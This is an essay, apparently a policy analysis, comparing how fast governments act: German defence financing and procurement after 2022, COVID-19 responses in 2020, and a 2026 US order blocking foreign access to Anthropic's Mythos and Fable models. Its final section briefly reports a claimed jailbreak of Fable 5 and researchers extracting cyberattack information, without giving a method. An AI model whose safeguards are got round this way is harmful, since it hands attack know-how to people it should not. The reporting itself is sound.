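### The fund and the debt brake

Germany's defence budget for 2021 was €47 billion, and NATO expected the country to spend 1.53 percent of national output on defence that year, according to Eurasia Review's *Germany Boosts Defense Spending In Response To Russia's War On Ukraine*. The governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberal Free Democrats had been reluctant to commit to NATO's target of 2 percent. In a speech published as *Policy statement by Olaf Scholz* (Scholz, 2022), the chancellor promised a one-off fund of €100 billion and defence spending above 2 percent "year after year". He also asked every party group in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to help write the fund into the constitution.

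He needed a constitutional amendment because of the debt brake, a rule that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of national output a year, with adjustments for recessions, financial transactions and emergencies (Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Handlungsbedarf bei der Bundeswehr*, 2025). At the output expected for 2025, the limit is about €15 billion, so the fund equaled more than six years of ordinary borrowing.

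Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the regional governments. The coalition fell well short of that in the Bundestag and needed votes from the Christian Democrats, the main opposition. Scholz's choice therefore gave the Christian Democrats a veto, but it also spared his three coalition parties a harder negotiation over which taxes to raise or programmes to cut. The amendment passed in June 2022 and gave the fund its own authority to borrow outside the debt brake.

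### From law to contract

The military funding that Germany approved in June 2022 led to few orders in the following year. The evidence comes from *Fit for war in decades* (Wolff, Burilkov and colleagues, 2024), which measures the build-up using every military order that the German defence ministry announced publicly from January 2020 to July 2024.

| Period | Length | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to June 2021 | 18 months | €47.8 billion |
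| January 2022 to June 2023 | 18 months | €27.3 billion |
| July 2023 to July 2024 | 13 months | €62.5 billion |

Germany ordered 43 percent less military equipment in the eighteen months that included the invasion than in a peacetime period of the same length. A few expensive ships or aircraft can distort such a comparison, and some purchases may never have been announced. But the data also contain no substantial orders from July 2021, shortly before a federal election, until April 2022, so the invasion came during a pause in procurement.

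Some large orders came early. Germany chose 35 American F-35 fighters soon after the war began, and in December 2022 the defense ministry announced an agreement to buy more than 600,000 rounds of ammunition for its Puma infantry fighting vehicles. Germany was slower to order tanks. Until July 2024 it had ordered only 18, all to replace tanks it had given to Ukraine, and then it ordered another 105.

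At the illustrative rates used earlier, the ratio between a leader and a follower would grow about 1.4-fold in the four months before the German law passed and fourfold in the sixteen months before orders rose. The year between the law and the rise in orders counts as build time, although factories had few new orders to fill during it.

In a step particular to Germany, the Bundestag's budget committee must approve every military purchase above €25 million before the contract is signed, even if parliament has already voted the money. About 530 projects in the fund's 2025 plan exceeded that threshold. On 4 November 2026, the committee cleared six projects worth nearly €1.5 billion, while a purchase of SPIKE-ER2 missiles was dropped from the list, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026), from a trade site on European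 defence.

The committee's vote probably takes much less time than the work before it, when officials have to specify what they want and agree a price. The vote also has some value as a check on spending. The Bundesrechnungshof found that the ministry had in a few cases used the fund to buy more items than it needed. The ministry replied that it pursued only projects with a documented need. In April 2023 it had declared time the top priority in procurement, which the auditors thought could make waste more likely.

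### From contract to payment

The government usually pays for weapons in stages as the manufacturer builds them, so spending lags behind contracts. *Bewirtschaftung des Sondervermögens „Bundeswehr“* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's written answer to questions from the Christian Democrats, gives yearly spending from the special fund for the military. The questions also listed the regular budget for military purchases, which was shrinking.

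| Year | Spent from the fund | Regular procurement budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | nothing | €9.8 billion |
| 2023 | €5.8 billion | €7.8 billion |
| 2024 | €17.2 billion | €2.7 billion |
| 2025 | €0.6 billion by 30 January | €2.5 billion (draft) |

In January 2025, almost three years after Scholz's speech, Germany had spent less than a quarter of the fund and expected to spend the rest by the end of 2027. But it had committed about €82 billion, or roughly four-fifths of the fund, counting money already paid, signed contracts and a reserve for interest. The response therefore looked much closer to complete when measured by commitments than by payments.

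The fund also replaced some of the money it was meant to supplement. If the regular procurement budget had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have provided about €9 billion more over 2023 and 2024 than it did. Germany spent €23 billion from the fund in those two years, so roughly 40 percent of that spending replaced regular funding. This estimate is rough because it compares budgeted amounts with actual payments. The Christian Democrats pointed out that the amendment's official explanation had described the fund's money as additional. The government replied that the fund and the regular budget had to be considered together, and that without the fund it could not have bought the F-35 or new Leopard 2 A8 tanks.

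### The Kiel estimates

Wolff and colleagues became widely known for a calculation of how long Germany would need to rebuild its forces. They took the number of weapons Germany had in 2004, subtracted the number it had in 2021, and divided the difference by the average number it ordered each year from February 2022 to July 2024:

years needed = (stock in 2004 − stock in 2021) / yearly orders

For howitzers this gives (978 − 121) / 8.8, or about 97 years. Counting from mid-2024, Germany would regain its 2004 stock in 2121.

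| Weapon | 2004 | 2021 | Ordered per year | Back to the 2004 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 423 | 226 | 14.0 | 2038 |
| Battle tanks | 2,398 | 339 | 49.2 | 2066 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 2,122 | 674 | 77.2 | 2043 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 3,646 | 2,067 | 770.0 | 2026 |
| Howitzers | 978 | 121 | 8.8 | 2121 |

They also estimated that Russia, at its July 2024 production rate, could produce in under three months as many tanks as Germany had in 2021. Much of that production came from refurbishing old Soviet vehicles, however, and they expected it to slow sometime after 2025 as the stocks of those vehicles ran down.

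The researchers call the replacement dates illustrative and give several reasons for caution. They chose 2004 without any military analysis, and Germany may not need 2,400 tanks against a Russia much smaller than the Soviet Union. The researchers also count an old tank as equal to a new one. They assume that every weapon arrives on the day Germany orders it, which makes the dates too early.

The weakest assumption is that orders will continue at the same rate. Before the order of July 2024, Germany had bought 18 tanks in almost two and a half years. At that rate it would have needed about 286 years to return to its 2004 stock, but a single order for 105 tanks cut the estimate to 42 years. Jones and colleagues found that budgets tend to change in jumps, so an average from a quiet period is a poor guide to when the next jump will come. The estimates are more useful as a measure of how little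 Germany had ordered by mid-2024 than as a forecast.

The study's figures on delivery times are more reliable because they come from the orders themselves. Where the ministry gave delivery dates, the wait was two to four years and had not shortened since the invasion. Fewer than half of the 221 items had both an earliest and a latest delivery date, and the share without a latest date was rising, so the actual wait was probably longer.

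Moritz Schularick, the president of the Kiel Institute, said in a press release that the promised change in military spending had so far proved to be "empty rhetoric". He called for a defence budget of at least €100 billion a year. The government, however, told the Christian Democrats in February 2025 that the improvements bought with the fund were significant. These assessments differed partly because the ministry could point to tens of billions of euros in signed contracts, while the researchers counted the heavy weapons available to the army. After subtracting what Germany had promised to Ukraine, they showed that the orders had barely changed that number.

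A follow-up study in June 2025, *Fit for war by 2030?* (Burilkov, Bushnell and colleagues, 2025), gave a more pessimistic near-term assessment. It found that Russia was still producing more of several kinds of weapon than four European countries combined, that European production had to rise about fivefold to tilt the balance decisively, and that delivery delays of three years or more persisted.

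### A collapsed coalition and a second amendment

The fund had postponed the argument about how to pay for defence in the long term. The government planned to hold the regular defence budget at around €52 billion a year until 2027, when the fund would be empty, and then raise it to €80 billion in 2028, but it did not say where the extra money would come from. The financial plan listed a gap of almost €30 billion for 2028 as a "need for action", and the Christian Democrats complained that Scholz intended to close it only after winning re-election.

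The debt brake therefore still slowed rearmament, even though parliament had exempted the fund from it. A company needs many years of orders to recover the cost of a new production line, and Wolff and colleagues argued that no German manufacturer could be sure of demand after 2027. Parliament had even reduced some advance commitments in the 2023 budget, including those for ammunition to be paid for four to six years later. This uncertainty probably lengthened delivery times, because firms had less reason to expand.

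In November 2024 the coalition collapsed over the budget. Parliament had not yet passed the 2025 budget, and at the end of May 2025 the audit office was still working from the old draft. The three parties had agreed to borrow for defence under a one-time exemption, but they could not settle the wider budget, which would have to accommodate any permanent increase in defence spending.

The second amendment followed in March 2025. It lets the government borrow, with no upper limit or end date, for defence, civil protection, the intelligence services, the security of information systems and aid to countries under illegal attack, once total spending on these exceeds 1 percent of national output. The government must still cover the first 1 percent, about €44 billion in 2025, within the ordinary rules. Lawmakers explained that a temporary fund did not suit a permanent task, and that the security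 order in Europe had changed fundamentally.

The Bundestag elected in 2021 passed this amendment before the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had agreed on a new coalition. The audit office delivered its opinion on the draft on 13 March, and the amendment was in force by the end of the month. Germany had now changed its constitution twice for rearmament, first in about four months and then within weeks. Far more time passed between the two amendments, while the parties left the long-term financing unresolved, than in adopting either one, even though each required a two-thirds majority.

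The Bundesrechnungshof objected that a state should pay for its permanent core tasks out of current revenue. A debt-funded defence budget depends on interest rates, and later governments may find it hard to sustain. The auditors expected companies to charge more for the same goods once they knew the buyer had almost unlimited money. They also warned against labelling ordinary spending as defence, such as spending on a motorway bridge that military convoys happen to cross. But they accepted that the reform gave the armed forces and industry the certainty they needed to plan.

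The auditors' concern about prices is in tension with the Kiel researchers' advice to order more. Germany had agreed to pay almost €1,000 for each round of Puma ammunition, and Wolff and colleagues blamed such prices on small, infrequent orders. Larger orders should lower unit costs if factories can expand or several firms compete, but probably not while a single supplier's factories are at full capacity.

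### SAFE

That year the European Union also adopted SAFE, a programme of defence loans, in about ten weeks, using a procedure that bypassed a European Parliament vote. Leaving the Parliament out drew a legal objection. The EU gained speed by removing a veto player, whereas Germany in 2022 had brought one in and still needed only about four months. A German constitutional amendment with opposition support is hard for a later majority to undo. A law adopted by a disputed shortcut takes effect sooner, but a court may reject the procedure after governments have begun to rely on the money.

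Governments must also still place orders after they borrow the money, and buying jointly can add delays. In November 2026 Finland authorised the purchase of 160 CV90 infantry fighting vehicles as part of a five-nation order that becomes binding only when all five countries have signed, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 198 · EUR 14 billion of Bundeswehr procurement money goes unspent* (2026). A larger joint order may be cheaper, but any of the five governments can delay it.

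### More money than the ministry can spend

The German defence budget for 2026 was about €108 billion, more than twice the 2021 figure and more than Schularick had demanded. The ministry could not spend it all, according to internal calculations obtained by the magazine Der Spiegel and cited in *14 Milliarden Euro Verteidigungsbudget bleiben ungenutzt* (2026). Großwald puts the unspent procurement money at about €14 billion, nearly twice the previous year's shortfall. As a result, the government will borrow less than planned, according to hartpunkt's *Minderausgaben des Verteidigungsministeriums im laufenden Jahr führen zu geringerer Kreditaufnahme* (2026).

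Germany can underspend while still placing orders, because payments slip whenever a manufacturer misses a deadline. But some orders are also late. In July 2026 the ministry's armaments chief, Carsten Stawitzki, warned of further delays to a planned order for up to 4,000 mobile fuel containers, according to *Rüstungsdirektor warnt vor Verzögerungen bei Beschaffung* (2026). Fuel containers are much simpler than fighter aircraft, so a lack of advanced technology cannot explain every delay.

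Deliveries lag further behind. In the summer of 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Verteidigung* reported that Germany was spending billions on its forces but had so far received little. This fits the delivery times in the Kiel data. Orders began to rise in the second half of 2023, and with a wait of two to four years, equipment ordered then would arrive between the second half of 2025 and the end of 2027. Equipment Germany orders at the end of 2026 would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030.

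The government nevertheless asked for more. In its draft budget for 2027, it set aside €109.7 billion for defence, including €55.8 billion for procurement, and planned to borrow €85.4 billion under the exemption from the debt brake, according to Großwald's *Klingbeil's 2027 Budget* (2026). The Bundestag passed the budget on 27 November 2026, a day after the reports of the €14 billion underspend.

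That budget also lets the ministry sign contracts worth €296.9 billion that fall due from 2028 onwards, on top of €349.5 billion authorised a year earlier. Gottschalk (2026), in *Aufrüstung auf Jahrzehnte*, criticises the practice, citing the audit office's calculation that, if the ministry used all of this authority, it would already have committed 68 percent of the planned defence budgets for 2028 and 2029. The present parliament would be deciding much of what the next one can spend, and he expects social programmes to bear most of the adjustment if Germany later returns defence to the ordinary budget. The long commitments also address the 2024 complaint that manufacturers had no reason to expand, but giving industry more certainty necessarily leaves later governments less freedom to change course.

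Whether the equipment arrives soon enough depends on Russia's timetable as well as Germany's. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in January 2024 that Russia might be able to attack a NATO country within five to eight years, which would mean between 2029 and 2032. Weapons ordered in late 2026 could arrive before that period starts or well into it. Germany has much of this time because Ukraine's army has kept Russian forces occupied while Germany changed its constitution, went through the collapse of its government and waited for its factories to produce weapons.

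## Government reaction times in the first months of COVID-19

Germany has had years to rearm, but governments had only weeks to respond to COVID-19 in early 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, and by early April almost every country had closed its schools. The pandemic tested how governments react to exponential growth, because infections doubled within days while deaths, the most visible harm, followed several weeks later.

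### What a week's delay costs

*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) uses a distribution of times from infection to death with a median of about 23 days. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about 1 percent of people infected in England at the start of the first wave died. Suppose, for illustration, that infections double every 5 days and that every death comes exactly 23 days after infection. One death today then implies about 100 infections 23 days ago, and daily infections have since grown by a factor of 2^(23/5), or about 24.

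| | Today | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that day | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| New infections that day | 2,400 | 6,400 |
| All infections so far | 17,500 | 46,000 |
| Deaths those infections will cause | 175 | 460 |

A government that waits a week sees only one or two more deaths a day, but the number of deaths it can no longer prevent rises by almost 300. The example is optimistic because it assumes that government restrictions would stop all new infections at once.

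By 12 March 2020, Britain had reported 590 COVID-19 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he thought people could not grasp how soon such small numbers would become very large, and that getting this across "was not always straightforward".

### Britain from January to March 2020

| Date | Days since the WHO declaration | Step |
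|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | 1 | Britain confirms its first cases |
| 5 March | 35 | England has its first death |
| 13 March | 43 | It is clear that cases are several times higher than officials had thought |
| 16 March | 46 | The government advises people to avoid contact with others |
| 18 March | 48 | It announces that schools will close |
| 23 March | 53 | It orders a lockdown |

Recognising the threat took most of this time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes the delay to limited testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry called February "a lost month", that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency committee meetings that month, and that work slowed during the school half-term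 holiday.

Ten more days passed between 13 March and the lockdown, long enough for infections to quadruple at the assumed rate. Johnson had a large majority, and the inquiry found that he often sidelined his cabinet, so veto players do not explain this delay. Uncertainty about the advice contributed to it. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, later testified that he had not pressed for a change of course sooner because officials had told him the alternative could make the following winter far worse. He had asked himself, "What if I persuade him to change tack and that is a disaster?" (quoted in Cronert 2022, *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*).

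Governments were still slow to act in autumn 2020, despite their experience earlier that year. Scientists advised the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not impose a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. England began its second lockdown on 5 November, although the inquiry thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made it unnecessary. In Northern Ireland, where rival parties share power, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions and ministers adopted four. Tsebelis's theory predicts this kind of partial agreement when veto players' preferences are far apart.

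### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government should have ordered the first lockdown a week earlier. It cited modelling in which the earlier lockdown led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020.

The figure comes from Knock and colleagues, who modelled transmission in England's seven health service regions. They fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital patients, test results and antibodies in donated blood, then changed the lockdown date and ran it again.

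| Lockdown | Deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| On 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The first week of delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9 and the second by about 2.7, close to the factor of 2.6 in the simple example. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could also have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had brought its autumn measures forward.

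Another model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, produced a larger estimate. In its simulation, acting a week earlier led to about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. A government that acts while infections are few can therefore prevent more deaths and lift its restrictions sooner.

#### Objections to the figure

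In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, director general of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, objected that the inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty by saying modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the conclusion on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence the inquiry had heard. The corrected description is more useful for measuring response time because it gives the effect of delaying the whole response by a week.

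Wood and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism. They inferred infection dates from daily hospital deaths and found that infections in England were already falling before the first lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started pointed to an even earlier peak. Knock and colleagues had found infections rising until the eve of the lockdown, but their model let the contact rate change direction only at twelve chosen dates. When two of the critics rebuilt the model without that restriction and corrected several other values, the late rise disappeared.

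If Wood and colleagues are right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already made infections fall before the compulsory order, so the order mattered less than the inquiry believed. Delay would still have done harm, since those earlier changes also came after weeks of growth. But the figure of 23,000 would then come from a model that misdated the peak, so it is safer to treat it as a rough estimate of the effect of acting a week earlier.

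The economist David Paton rejected the figure in UnHerd (2025). He cited an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average, and another study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. An average across countries that locked down at different stages does not show how much difference locking down a week earlier would have made in England. Paton also complained that the inquiry never weighed the harms of lockdowns against their benefits. That comparison matters for judging whether the government should have acted sooner, but not for measuring how long it took to act.

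### Laws in days, vaccines in months

Once governments had decided to act, legislatures moved very quickly.

| Measure | Start | Finish | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Bill introduced, 19 March 2020 | Law, 25 March | 6 |
| The American CARES Act | First Senate version, 19 March | Law, 27 March | 8 |
| Britain's wage subsidy | Announcement, 20 March | Applications open, 20 April | 31 |
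| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in Britain | Virus genome published, 11 January | Approval, 2 December | 326 |

The Coronavirus Act allowed officials to detain people who might be infectious and ministers to ban gatherings. The Commons passed it in one day without a vote. As in 1940, the government built on earlier work, in this case a bill that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic. Ministers imposed the lockdown under a 1984 public health law rather than the new act, through regulations that the Commons did not debate until May 2020. By that month, more than 100 countries had passed emergency legislation.

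The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion, more than two and a half times the American defence budget for fiscal 2026, which Congress took nine months to pass. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0, and the first payments reached households about two weeks after President Trump signed it. Germany also acted quickly. Its debt brake, which later delayed rearmament, has an emergency exception that needs only a majority of the Bundestag's members. In March 2020 the Bundestag used it to approve €156 billion of borrowing two days after the cabinet agreed the plan.

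This money was easier to approve than money for weapons because it went straight to households and firms in every constituency, governments borrowed it without cutting other programmes, and the danger was on the news every night. Sending money to people also requires little to be built.

However much they spent, governments could not immediately buy things that did not yet exist. On 12 March Britain stopped testing most people with mild symptoms, because its laboratories could not process enough samples. The shortage lengthened the recognition lag as well as the build time, since ministers could not tell how far the virus had spread without enough tests.

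Developing a vaccine took most of 2020, but designing it took very little time. Moderna, an American company, injected its first trial volunteer on 16 March, 65 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome and a week before Britain's lockdown. Trials to show that the vaccines worked and were safe took up most of the remaining months. Governments shortened the wait by paying manufacturers to start production before the trial results were available, much as Attlee's ministers approved a reactor before they had decided to build a bomb. Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine before any other country, but only about a million people there had received a first dose by the end of the year. This speed depended on decades of earlier research into the underlying technology.

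### Were democracies slower?

Researchers soon asked whether democracies had reacted more slowly than autocracies, and they reached conflicting answers.

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (2020), Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues studied how soon after their first reported case 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted nationwide measures such as closing schools and workplaces. The study covered 15 January to 30 March 2020. Each additional point on a democracy index from 0 to 100 was associated with a rate of adoption about 6 percent lower on any given day, with a margin of error from 12 percent lower to almost no difference.

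Neighbours had a clearer influence. Each additional country in the same region that had adopted a measure raised a country's rate of adoption by 32 percent, whereas its own death rate predicted adoption poorly. About four-fifths of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although the virus had reached them at different times and their health systems differed widely. Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments copied each other, and that stronger democracies did so more readily. Copying probably helped slow-moving governments to act, but may have led others to act before they needed to.

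In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) compared how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces and ordered people to stay at home. They found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and that the most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow. They attribute this to entrenched rights, which are hard to override. But many democracies took the same measures once the threat of death became severe, and the differences among democracies were large and unexplained.

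Cronert found the opposite for school closures in 170 countries. An increase in democracy from about Turkey's level to about Chile's was associated with closing schools 8 to 11 days sooner. He attributes the difference to elections, since leaders who face real competition for office fear blame for doing too little. El Salvador, an elected government with a weak administration, announced that its schools would close on 11 March, before it had reported a case. On 9 March, Egypt's education minister publicly refused to close schools, citing the stock exchange and tourism among other reasons. The government closed them a few days later, 30 days after the country's first case.

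Cronert also tested whether political constraints slowed governments. Neither an index of such constraints, nor a presidential system, nor strong regional governments made a statistically significant difference. This fits the suggestion that veto players can act together when a sudden threat alarms them all. However, school closures are an easy case for fast action, since most governments can order them without passing a law.

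#### Why the answers differ

The OECD study includes few non-democracies, so it mainly compares stronger democracies with weaker ones. The studies also measure different actions, and a democracy could be quick to take one and slow to take another. In Cronert's wider data, democracies were not quicker to order people to stay at home, which restricts personal freedom much more than closing a school does.

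Copying between governments makes the comparison harder still. If ten European governments closed their schools in the same week because they saw Italy's hospitals fill up, their decisions are not ten independent observations of how democracies behave. Cronert adjusts for region and for the spread of infection among neighbours, but warns against treating his results as proof of causation.

Reaction times are counted from reported cases, so a government that tests little or hides cases also appears to respond faster than it did. To check for this, Cronert assumed that the least democratic and least capable governments had reported their cases a week late and missed half of them. His results did not change, though the real errors may have been larger.

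Later studies disagree on whether democracies reacted more slowly. One, covering 186 countries and eleven kinds of measure, including financial support, found that the type of political system had almost no consistent effect on speed after allowing for factors such as income, infections and the quality of government. In Transforming Society, Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki report that democracies in their study of 106 countries imposed looser restrictions in the first 100 days and got less benefit from them, possibly because they acted late. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* finds that the capacity of the state mattered more for death rates than its accountability to citizens. The evidence does not support a general rule that democracies are slow in an emergency.

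### Wuhan, Taiwan and South Korea

China responded slowly at first and then extremely fast. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a cluster of patients with an illness like SARS, a related disease that had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours. The city's health commission announced cases of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December but said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. A Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities ordered the laboratory to close the next day.

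Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, where they built a hospital in about ten days. If infections doubled every 5 days, they would have grown sixteenfold in the twenty days between the first announcement and the confirmation. China's authoritarian system let the government act within days, but it also gave local officials reasons to hide bad news and the power to silence a doctor who spread it. Wood and colleagues note that Chinese researchers then shared clinical data fairly openly, and that their papers from late January onwards helped other countries identify who was most at risk.

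Taiwan and South Korea, both democracies, responded faster than Britain. Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, the day of the city's announcement, and opened an emergency command centre on 20 January, the day before Taiwan's first case. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, a week after their country's first case, and approved the first commercial test on 4 February. Taiwan recorded seven deaths in 2020 and South Korea about 900, and neither government ordered a national lockdown.

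Taiwan and South Korea had done much of their preparation years earlier. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government afterwards reorganised its disease control. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Earlier outbreaks had also shown officials in both countries what the first signs of an epidemic looked like.

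These cases also show a weakness in using school closures to measure how fast governments reacted. Singapore began screening travellers from Wuhan on 2 January, three weeks before its first case, but did not close its schools until 75 days after that case, which makes it slow by Cronert's main measure. He finds more generally that countries with effective administrations closed schools later but introduced testing and contact tracing sooner, because they had milder options to try first.

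### How a virus differs from a rival state

Unlike a virus, a state with an AI lead could adjust its plans to its rivals' responses. It could offer terms that split a coalition, threaten a government that prepares against it, or attack before its opponent's defences are ready, as Japan did in 1941. A developer can also hide its strongest AI system's capabilities by keeping the system entirely private. By contrast, although officials in Wuhan concealed information, any good laboratory could study the virus once samples were available.

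Governments also had little to gain from a neighbour's epidemic and could freely copy one another's restrictions. After an AI-driven shift in power, by contrast, some governments may prefer to side with the stronger state, and those that try to counterbalance it may have to compete for the same chips and engineers.

Delay also did more harm with the virus than it would with AI. Infections could quadruple in ten days, while an AI capability that doubled every four months would grow by about 6 percent in that time. Governments facing an AI lead would therefore have more time to decide, but less visible harm to prompt a decision.

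The largest difference between imposing a lockdown and balancing against an AI lead is how much a government would have to build. A government could close schools and ban gatherings by announcement, using police and public health laws it already had. Balancing against an AI lead would require data centres, electricity and trained staff, so developing and producing vaccines is a closer comparison than imposing lockdowns.

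## Foreign governments' loss of access to Claude Mythos and Fable in June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Governments and banks in other countries spent the next two months trying to get access to it. Some had just succeeded when, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

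Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were frontier models, among the most capable AI systems at the time. Most of the June dates in the table come from *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Date | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 0 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
| About the start of June | about 55 | It extends access to institutions in fifteen partner countries |
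| 9 June | 63 | It releases Fable 5 to customers worldwide |
| 12 June | 66 | The US government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | 80 | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | 84 | It lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### A model held back for its hacking ability

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human guidance.

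Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven American launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to use the model to find and repair the worst flaws before hackers could get one with similar abilities. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and promised participants up to $100 million of free use.

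Financial regulators abroad reacted within days, partly because many banks run on old software. On 10 April officials from Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). On 15 April two British ministers warned businesses in an open letter that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offense" than any model the government's AI Security Institute had tested. Supervisors at the European Central Bank were preparing to question the banks they oversee through routine contacts rather than a special meeting.

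A group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and declared the British financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). India's finance minister held an emergency meeting the next day with the central bank and the national cybersecurity agency. Singapore's central bank called in the heads of major banks, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

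These regulators could act quickly because they already supervised the banks and needed only to call a meeting. It is less clear how much the meetings achieved. On 20 April JPMorgan Chase was the only bank with confirmed access to Mythos, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026). So most of the British institutions that called themselves prepared two days later had probably never tried the model on their own systems.

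British ministers could describe the danger because their own institute had tested the model. Most other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and the British published. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament on 5 May that his government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume it would always get "early access to every frontier model". Germany's central bank called for European access, but the Swiss financial regulator warned that making such models available to everyone would itself create a "systemic risk".

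The White House was already influencing who could use the model. Within weeks of the announcement, it blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, ORF Middle East reports. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the company also offered access to the EU in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Most of these governments had waited about eight weeks after hearing of the model for a chance to use it.

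### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking or dangerous biology. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 June, the day after the release, a well-known user of the social network X claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack.

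The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Stanciuc reports that several observers considered this the first export control on particular AI models rather than on the chips that run them.

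#### The government's reason

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials told Anthropic in conversation that they had learned of a jailbreak. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive first raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not say whether this was true, according to S&P Global (2026).

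Kessler also explained that the department had been able to act so fast by using an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but none of them has to approve an is-informed letter.

The Commerce Department issued the order three days after Fable 5's release, which supports the earlier suggestion that a government can restrict exports quickly when the executive can act alone. Roosevelt could also act alone in 1940, but he spent months making sure that his exchange of destroyers for bases was legal. Similar legal doubts did not delay the Commerce Department. Export specialists questioned whether it had the authority to issue the order, since foreign customers use the models over the internet and Anthropic ships nothing abroad.

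#### Anthropic's objection

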